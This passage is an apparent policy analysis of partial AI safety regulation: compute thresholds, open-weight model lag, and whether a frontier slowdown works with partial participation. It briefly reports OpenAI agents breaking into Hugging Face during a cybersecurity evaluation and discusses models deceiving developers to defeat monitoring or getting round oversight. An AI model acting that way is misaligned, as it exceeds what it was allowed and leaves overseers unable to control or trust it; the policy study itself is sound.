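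In this example, a standard for the specialist alone reduces safety if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. A lower standard changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved. A higher standard makes the product safer but leaves the specialist worse off.

Standards for both companies can make the product safer and raise both companies' profits. Without a rule, each company ignores the revenue its safety work brings the other, so both do too little. They could promise to do more, but the specialist would gain by breaking its promise once the developer had invested, and the developer knows this. A binding standard removes the problem. With the standards in the last row, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises by about 17%.

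Laufer and colleagues prove that a rule can also backfire with other numbers. If costs take this general form and both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule, some weak standard for the specialist alone will reduce safety. In their simulations, letting the companies negotiate how to share the revenue did not prevent this reduction.

### What the model assumes

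Laufer and colleagues did not test this theory on real companies. It depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, companies would not invest in safety without a rule, so a weak standard could not reduce that investment.

The developer must also expect the specialist to obey the rule. If enforcement were lax and the developer cut its own safety work, the specialist might not make up for the cut, and the developer would lose more revenue.

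The specialist must also be able to meet the standard without the developer's help. A company that adapts someone else's model might add filters and human review but be unable to remove a dangerous ability from the model itself. If that kept it from meeting the standard, it would leave the market unless the developer helped, so the developer would have a reason to keep investing.

Most of the analysis covers only one developer and one specialist, and competition could change the result. A specialist facing a costly safety standard might switch to a developer with a safer model. A developer with many customers in unregulated fields would also have reason to keep its model safe for them. Laufer and colleagues leave competition to future research.

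### A first step or an obstacle?

A partial rule that does little good at first may still help bring about a wider one. It lets people develop methods and collect evidence, and it can give adopters a reason to want their competitors bound too. Chrome's logging rule for website certificates applied to one class of certificate before it covered them all. DNA manufacturers that screen voluntarily now support a law to bind the rest, but 17 years have passed since their first agreement, and nobody can tell whether Congress would already have acted without the voluntary scheme.

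A partial measure can also spread before anyone knows whether it works. Evans and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration encouraged other companies to make painkillers that were harder to misuse, and five states required insurers to cover them. Canada debated making such designs compulsory for drugs like OxyContin. According to *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, the proposal was controversial partly because most Canadian opioid deaths did not involve injecting or snorting pills.

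Sometimes a weak rule directly blocks a stronger one. In 1965 the US Congress required a mild health warning on cigarette packets. The same law stopped the Federal Trade Commission and the states from requiring warnings in cigarette advertisements until mid-1969, although the commission had already adopted a rule requiring them.

Whether a harmful partial rule is worth adopting therefore depends on how it affects the timing of a wider one. Suppose a partial rule adds 5 units of harm a year for three years, and a wider rule would prevent 30 units a year. The partial rule adds 15 units of harm, so it reduces harm overall if it brings the wider rule forward by more than six months. If it instead delays the wider rule by a year, the total added harm is 45 units.

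## How much of AI do current rules cover, and what stays outside?

By December 2026, most of the largest American AI developers were subject to at least one set of safety rules, but those rules don't cover all of their models. California's law applies only to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer. Few rules cover what people do with an open-weight model after they download it, and the best of these models are only about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones.

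### The main rules in December 2026

Six sets of rules matter most for developers of advanced general-purpose models. Three are laws and three are voluntary.

| Rule | Trigger | Who is in | Who is out | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Offering such a model in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Any provider, European or foreign | Models that never reach the EU market | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
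| EU code of practice for these models | Signature | 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, plus xAI for the safety chapter | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | None of its own, but the Act still applies |
| California's SB 53 | A model above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers of such models | Models at or below the line | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
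| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as California's | Developers whose models have a link to New York | Models at or below the line, and academic research at New York universities | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Signature | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | All other developers, including Microsoft and Amazon | None |
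| Paris Call, November 2026 | Signature | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | The United States, China, Google, Meta | No deadlines or common risk limits to enforce |

The two state laws are similar because New York rewrote its own in March 2026 to follow California's (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

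These laws mainly require disclosure. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, while New York will allow 72 hours. Smaller developers with a model above the threshold also have some duties, but California's penalty clause covers only large developers.

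The original version of New York's bill also required a yearly independent audit and prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators removed both provisions.

The White House commitment does call for outside review. 央视新闻's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the signing, lists four layers of control: internal monitoring, a team to keep it working, an independent outside assessor, and a board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems. President Trump called the document morally binding, but it has no legal force and no penalties. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the approach as self-regulatory. The two state laws do have penalties, but they don't require an audit.

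The Paris Call is weaker still. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that its signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents.

The maximum fines also differ widely. California's is $1 million per violation, and the EU's is 3 per cent of annual revenue. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, and the EU maximum would be nearly $2 billion. An early version of the Californian bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but even that would have been small for a company of this size. Bad publicity may worry the largest developers more than a state fine.

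### Refusing to sign

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU code, the White House commitment and the Paris Call, all of which are voluntary. Google signed the code and the White House commitment but not the Paris Call. Microsoft signed the code and the Paris Call, and Meta signed only the White House commitment. Measuring coverage by signatures therefore gives a different answer for each document, although many of the companies and models are the same.

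Signing a code matters least when the law already imposes the duties behind it. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU code in August 2025, while Meta refused. The AI Act duties behind the code began to apply the next day, to Meta as well as to the signatories. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must find another way to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

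Meta's refusal therefore does not reduce the Act's nominal coverage. It may make compliance harder to check, because officials can't hold Meta to the same agreed text as its competitors.

None of the main Chinese developers is on the Commission's list. The Act still binds them if they offer their models in the EU, but enforcement may be difficult, as American states found with foreign pornography sites. Even a successful order to withdraw an open-weight model would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

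### How compute thresholds lose coverage without evasion

Legislators chose training computation as a trigger because a developer can estimate it in advance and because, for years, more computation generally meant a more capable model. The second reason has weakened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of the computation used had typically been too high.

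California counts the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages of training, as well as for the original run. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the models still fall outside the law because Anthropic's figure already includes those stages.

The word "most" allows for some large models. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, California's law covers the models that legislators were most worried about and misses many of the others.

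As with the pornography sites, coverage depends on what one counts. If three of a developer's ten new models are above the law's threshold and customers use those three for 60% of their work, the law covers 30% of the models but 60% of the use. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to calculate this for Claude.

California's law requires transparency reports and incident reports only for frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer of a frontier model doesn't have to file either report for its models below that threshold, though the law encourages developers to report incidents involving such models.

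None of this involves evasion. Developers want to train models more cheaply anyway, and a model that needs less computation may fall below a threshold as a side effect. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate continues, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take

10^26 / 6^t

operations after t years. That is about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. A model with that capability would be below California's line almost at once and below the EU's after about 15 months.

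A fixed computation threshold can work for monitoring the most advanced developers, as long as they keep training larger models. If the aim is to cover every model with a given dangerous ability, the threshold misses more of them each year, because developers further behind can reach the same ability with less computation. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, and they acknowledged in the law that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks later.

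The loss is harder to notice because AI laboratories usually keep the amount of computation they use for training confidential, for competitive reasons. Until December, outsiders could therefore easily have assumed that California's law covered most new Claude models. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers.

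### Should the line be 10^25 or 10^26?

The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations is a tenth of California's 10^26, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be above the EU's threshold but below California's. The EU's threshold is also more flexible, because a developer above it can contest the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that is capable enough. In California, a model at or below 10^26 operations does not count as a frontier model.

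Anthropic now favours the lower compute threshold for the United States. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company saw 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it supported California's bill, and has proposed 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He also wanted regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run.

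On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 operations. He argued that it could impose costs on smaller developers and so help better-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The article puts the cutoff at about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models.

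Anthropic's figures, published four days later, weaken that comparison, since some models that advanced the frontier were evidently much closer to 10^25 than to 10^27. The worry about small developers is more serious, but a revenue test can address much of it. California imposes its heaviest duties only on companies with over $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic's proposal also concerns large developers. Developers that offer their models in Europe are already subject to the lower threshold.

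If efficiency improves sixfold each year, lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would offset only about 15 months of progress.

Compute thresholds can also miss models made by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computation. New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended version dropped that provision. A company could therefore train a model above the 10^26 threshold, keep it for internal use and sell only a distilled version that falls below the threshold. It might do so simply because the small model is cheaper to run.

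### Models that never leave the company

The most capable models may not be for sale. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, notes that the article's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had published a similar chart that also included an unreleased November model.

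A rule that begins at release doesn't cover models used only inside the company that built them. The EU's Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. California's law applies earlier, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a frontier model. The company's safety framework must then cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York will require similar summaries.

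The Assembly's analysis says that legislators removed assessments of internal models from the disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential, so the public won't see either. Some secrecy is justified, because an assessment might describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. But outsiders cannot check whether a summary is accurate, and the developer decides what to assess. The requirement also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its three internal models exceed that threshold.

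A model can do harm before its release, as happened in July 2026. The independent evaluator METR investigated the following month and found that OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying only on the 10^26 threshold had left the incident outside regulation.

Even with a lower threshold, the incident might not have been reportable in California. The law counts stolen model weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also counts catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in that injured nobody and caused less damage than that would count only if the model had deceived its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. The deception would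 also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

An adopter's safeguard matters less if customers can get an equally capable model elsewhere without it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on an index of AI capabilities.

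On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Fable 5.2 led all public models with 368.

The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day each day because nobody released a better open-weight model.

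The lag also depends on the skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the general lag at about four months in September. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity, where the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. That estimate dates from October, before Kimi's weights were available. All three estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones that the public can use. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

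When a developer of closed models adds a new safeguard against misuse of a dangerous ability, people can probably find a similar ability in an open-weight model three to seven months later. That is enough time to be useful for repairing software or warning likely victims, but too short for most legislation. New York's amended law, for instance, takes effect nine months after the governor signed it.

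An open-weight model can come from a developer that follows the rules. Amazon and Mistral both signed the EU code, which can govern how they test a model and what they document before release. Once someone has downloaded the weights, however, the developer can no longer see what that person does with the model or cut off access to it, so the code does not reach that use.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and restraint by an outsider

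Some companies outside these pledges still take precautions. Moonshot signed neither the EU code nor the White House commitment, but it removed cyberattack material from the data it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

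The precaution reduced a possible gain of 57.5 points by 9.5, or about a sixth. The model that anyone can now download is still far better at hacking than the one before it. Much of the remaining gain probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot couldn't remove without ruining the product.

Filtering the training data suits open-weight models better than most safeguards do, because users can remove a model's trained refusals fairly cheaply but will find it harder to add knowledge the model never learned.

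In the formula for effective coverage, all use of Kimi counts as ungoverned, whatever Moonshot does. But the precaution may lower h, the harm caused by each displaced task, which determines whether a partial rule backfires. A careful developer outside the rules can therefore do more to reduce harm than an adopter that complies in name only. However, Moonshot can drop the precaution with its next model and would not have to tell any regulator.

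### Who uses models outside the rules?

Attackers use open models and illegal resellers, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre linked to cheaper attacks in a November 2026 warning. According to CyberScoop, the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all those the agency had seen.

Some attackers buy illegal access to adopters' closed models through resellers, so open-weight models are evidently not good enough for every attacker, perhaps because of their longer lag in cybersecurity. Adopters' customer checks are therefore still worth improving. But the agency did not report how many attackers used each route, or how many had first tried an ordinary account and lost it.

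Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. Almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, for example by uploading sensitive company information to free public tools.

An employee who does this escapes the employer's rule but not necessarily the developer's. If the tool is ChatGPT, the employer loses its record of the work, but OpenAI, which signed all three voluntary documents, may still have one. The survey's figure also counts rule-breaking whatever the motive. Some employees may want to avoid oversight, but others may prefer a tool they already know or may never have read the policy. The answers are also nearly two years old, and many employers have since bought their own AI tools.

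### Did rules push people there, or did price?

Most use of open-weight models probably has nothing to do with escaping safety rules. Mozilla calculated in September 2026 that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. Another open model was two points behind Fable 5 at 30% of the price. A company with a lot of routine work would find these models attractive under any set of laws.

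Cloutier and colleagues describe the summer of 2026 as a breakthrough for open models. Earlier open models had attracted attention but little paid work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers had been buying from Anthropic. Fireworks, which runs such models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. That was twice the volume OpenAI's developer service had handled at the end of March, but the comparison overstates Fireworks's relative size because demand grew quickly in the months between.

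These customers use a company's servers, so someone could log or screen what they do. Much open-weight activity is outside the rules because legislators placed the duties on developers, not because it happens on private computers where nobody could see it.

Nobody has yet separated the effect of rules from that of price in AI, as Buchak and colleagues tried to do for mortgages. A study could compare regions, as Brown and colleagues compared states. Suppose, with invented figures, that closed models handle 80 of every 100 agent tasks in each of two groups of countries. One group then requires identity checks for closed models. A year later, closed models handle 70 of every 100 tasks in that group and 73 in the other. Ten tasks have moved where the checks apply, but seven would probably have moved anyway, as in the other group. The rule accounts for the other three, so m is 3/80, or about 4%.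 An estimate based only on the group with checks would be 10/80, or 12.5%.

The study would have to choose a rule that customers notice. California's and New York's laws require developers to write frameworks and report incidents, which barely affects customers and gives them little reason to leave. Customers are more likely to leave over refused requests, identity checks and closed accounts, which often result from developers' own policies. A developer could therefore lose customers because of its safety measures even in a place with no AI law.

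## Would a slowdown work if only some frontier developers joined?

In 2026, several heads of the largest AI companies said that the development of frontier models, the most capable ones, should slow down. Partial adoption is a particular problem for a slowdown. A company that keeps logs has them even if its competitors keep none, but if it slows down alone, a competitor may build the same model a few weeks later.

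### The proposals

On 4 June Anthropic called for an industry-wide pause, warning that AI might soon be able to improve itself without meaningful human involvement (Fortune, 2026). According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the call applied only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions, with effective verification. Anthropic wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately but would accomplish much less. In a passage quoted in *What's Happening Now*, it said a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing.

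In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that this let people sign even if they weren't convinced it was time to slow down. By a count he quotes, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition.

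Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous releases. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for a slowdown in the improvement of AI models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

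A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed on 30 November and set out principles for a US law and some steps Anthropic would take alone. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It had moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects as well. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

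| Proposal | Who must join | What slows | How others check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June report | Well-resourced laboratories in several countries | Frontier training | No agreed method |
| July petition | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Tools that governments would help to develop |
| September essay, step 1 | Each frontier company, starting with Anthropic | Nothing directly | Outside evaluators with an employee's access |
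| September essay, step 2 | Frontier companies in democracies | The rate of "unchecked" progress | The same evaluators |
| September essay, step 3 | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Possibly the speed at which AI improves itself | No agreed method |
| November proposal for a law | Frontier companies under US law | Use of a much stronger new model to improve later ones, for 60 to 90 days at first | Audits and evaluators |
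| Anthropic's own steps | Anthropic | The same use, for 14 days, and the next pretraining run, by at least six weeks | Evaluators, whose role includes checking commitments |

Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the September essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too, and said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

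Some of this agreement may not last once companies have to settle the details, because a company can endorse a slower pace without specifying one. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argued that nobody knew what pacing meant or how anyone would enforce it.

### How long could the leaders wait?

Amodei saw a limit to how much developers in democracies could slow down. In a passage Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that Chinese developers would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead.

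If all the adopters stop and the outsiders continue at their former pace, the outsiders will reach the frozen frontier in as many months as they were behind. If every leading closed developer stopped and the Chinese open-weight developers did not, this would take about three months, which is their present lag. If Anthropic stopped alone, it would take only as long as Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google, which may be a few weeks or nothing.

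For safety, the more important date is when somebody first builds a dangerous model. Suppose that this level lies D months of progress beyond today's frontier, at the former pace. Without a slowdown, the leaders get there after D months. If the leaders stop and the outsiders move at a fraction b of their former pace, the outsiders get there after

(D + g) / b

months. With D set at 12 for illustration:

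| Leaders' head start (g) | Outsiders' pace (b) | Outsiders reach the frozen frontier | Outsiders reach the dangerous level | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 3 months | 15 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 75% | 4 months | 20 months | 8 months |
| 3 months | 125% | 2.4 months | 12 months | none |
| 6 months | 100% | 6 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 75% | 8 months | 24 months | 12 months |

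If outsiders keep their pace, the delay can't exceed the leaders' head start. In the first row, the leaders could gain the full three months by cutting their speed by a fifth, so that 12 months of progress takes 15. They would then arrive at the same time as the outsiders. If they stopped completely, they would gain no more time, and an outsider would get there first.

This supports Amodei's preference for slowing over stopping, but only if b is close to 100%. A fall in the outsiders' pace to 75% helps more than doubling the head start.

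### Would outsiders keep their pace?

Outsiders probably learn a lot from the leaders. They can train on the output of the leaders' models, copy published methods, and avoid approaches that the leaders have already tried without success. *America First* considers it very plausible that slowing American developers would also slow open models from the rest of the world, though it is unsure how to measure each factor's contribution.

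*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from Astral Codex Ten, puts America's advantage in computing power at about tenfold. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, that disadvantage should by itself put a Chinese developer roughly 15 months behind, but the measured lag is three months. Chinese developers may save the other year by following the leaders, in which case they would slow down a lot without leaders to follow. But the tenfold figure compares countries rather than single training runs, and many of Anthropic's recent models took less computation than outsiders had assumed. A Chinese laboratory may have enough chips for a run of that size, and then it would hardly slow at all.

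Other effects would speed outsiders up. Customers who want the newest abilities would switch to outsiders that still offered them, and researchers who disliked the slowdown could go to work for those outsiders. Neither effect needs to be large to cancel a three-month delay, as the third row of the table shows.

The head start is also uncertain, because the leaders have stronger unreleased models and Chinese companies may have some too. *America First* points out that companies could slow the release of new abilities while making nearly the same progress internally. Outsiders would then have less to copy and the leaders' head start would grow, but safety researchers would gain little time before the leaders reached a dangerous level.

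Anthropic's 14-day waiting period looks small on this scale. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, so waiting 14 days for each would delay that point by 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Both totals are upper limits, because a company can keep using its older models for research during the wait.

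The 84 days would be slightly shorter than the present lead over open-weight models, but 12 to 18 months would be longer. A law of that kind would need either Chinese participation or outsiders who slow down when the leaders do.

### A prisoner's dilemma?

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, everyone may be safer if all developers slow down, but any developer that slows down alone risks defeat. Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much the developers fear a catastrophe.

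In an example with invented numbers, two equal developers compete for a market worth 100. If both slow down or both race, they split it equally. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both slow down, 20% if one races and 30% if both race. Each developer's payoff is its share of the market minus the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would suffer from one.

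| Cost of a catastrophe to each | Both slow | It races, the other slows | It slows, the other races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 60 | 0 | 20 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 240 | 38 | 32 | −28 | −22 | Do the same as the other |
| 400 | 30 | 0 | −60 | −70 | Slow, whatever the other does |

At a cost of 100, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers would prefer to slow together, but each does better by racing. Learning that the other has slowed doesn't remove the incentive to race, because it raises the value of racing from 45 to 60. An agreement would need to penalize racing by more than 20 to make slowing the better choice in every case.

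Between 200 and 300, the game becomes an assurance game, in which each side prefers to slow if the other does, so verification can be enough to get both to slow. At 240, a developer should slow if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Above 300, it should slow even if it is certain the other will race.

That last result depends on a lone slowdown reducing the risk, here from 30% to 20%. In a weakest-link case, where one reckless developer is as dangerous as two, no developer gains by slowing alone, however bad a catastrophe would be.

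Public statements reveal little about which game the companies are in. Whether the cost is 100 or 240, both developers are better off if they slow together, so an executive in either case could sincerely call for a joint slowdown. The two cases would look different only when one developer thought it could race unnoticed.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race among any number of teams. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the team's safety level. Against a rival that takes no precautions, a team with a capability lead of 0.3 can therefore win with a safety level of almost 0.3, while a team with a lead of 0.1 can win only with a safety level below 0.1.

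In their model, extra teams and greater hostility between teams can make disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, since a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners.

This complicates the case for openness about AI development. Evaluators who confirm that a competitor has kept its promise could make others more willing to slow down. But charts of unreleased models, like those that Anthropic and OpenAI published in late 2026, let competitors see how close the race is. The race model assumes a single winner and no agreements, so it can't show which effect would be larger.

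### Should one developer go first?

Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). His position corresponds to the bottom row of the game above.

A lone stop by Anthropic might delay a dangerous model by only weeks, which counts against his argument. But this timing calculation leaves out the second half of SURA. If a company gave up tens of billions of dollars because it considered its own product too dangerous, that might prompt governments to act. A company can try this only once, and nobody can say how likely it is to work.

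One developer has already paused training without an agreement. According to Axios, Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to do so. The break-in threatened OpenAI's own reputation and exposed it to legal liability, so the company had a selfish reason to pause that it would not have for a danger shared by everyone.

Amodei argues for going first because he expects other companies to follow. He writes that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies soon become much more interested in it. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account. But hosting evaluators takes few resources, while slowing down could make a company lose its place in the market, so competitors may admit evaluators without slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's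 effort to stay ahead induces others to race.

David Sacks, the former Trump administration adviser, argued the opposite, that a slowdown lets less careful adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture". These two points conflict, because a company that accepted the dare would give up the lead he wants to protect.

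Mowshowitz responds to the worry about China by saying that America has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to restrain China. Anthropic likewise describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial and wants to defend it with export controls. Astral Codex Ten estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%. That may be right for testing and disclosure, but a wait of 60 to 90 days for each new model is a much larger demand.

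### Commercial motives

A leading company has a selfish reason to want everyone to slow down, which is to preserve its lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it asked for a slowdown. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but concludes that the industry cannot restrain itself. His companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. It also objects to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because supervisors can rely on the threat of serious government penalties.

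A self-interested leading developer would propose a joint slowdown and refuse to slow down alone, as Anthropic did in June. But a sincerely concerned one would do the same in the middle row of the game. Steps that require the company to give something up are better evidence of concern, and the six-week delay to its next model is a modest example. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to hurt the company.

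A company's motive for slowing down matters more under a promise than under a rule with outside checks and penalties. A company that slowed down for commercial reasons would have no reason to keep its promise once it fell behind.

### Views from China

Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. The researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai took Anthropic's June proposal seriously enough to analyse it at length, but they doubted the company's motives and the proposal's chances of success. Anthropic had filed confidentially for its share sale three days before calling for a pause, and it released two new models five days after the call. The researchers also cited a report that Anthropic had sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations, which they thought made its appeal less persuasive.

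Their larger objection was that the pace of AI research depends increasingly on governments. They argued that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily, and that competing states could use a pause agreed between companies as a rhetorical weapon. This is the view of one academic group, not of the Chinese government or of companies such as Moonshot.

Even if China weren't suspicious, it would have a reason to refuse, because a joint slowdown preserves the leader's advantage. Amodei also wants to keep controls on chip exports alongside cooperation. In the middle row of the game, each side gets 38 if both slow and 32 if it races alone. If the agreement left the follower with 40% of the market instead of half, its payoff from slowing would drop to 28, so it would do better by racing. A follower might therefore need something in return for slowing, such as access to chips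 or to the benefits of the leaders' models.

Amodei thinks some agreements with China would be easier to reach than others. The easiest would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. The first two would not require either country to give up its place in the race. In the second essay, he welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

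### Could a hidden project escape notice?

Today's outsiders, such as Meta and Moonshot, are easy to identify because they announce their models. Secret projects would become the main worry only after nearly every developer had joined, when a single secret developer could gain the most.

Fudan University considers verification a serious obstacle. Inspectors can look at missile silos, but a company can train a model inside a private data centre, and outsiders can hardly see improvements in algorithms. No independent body or common standard exists for checking that a laboratory has stopped, and some AI work is moving onto classified military networks. Anthropic also acknowledged in its June report that AI would be harder to verify than nuclear weapons. Embedded evaluators help only at companies that let them in, and even there they might not learn of a project elsewhere.

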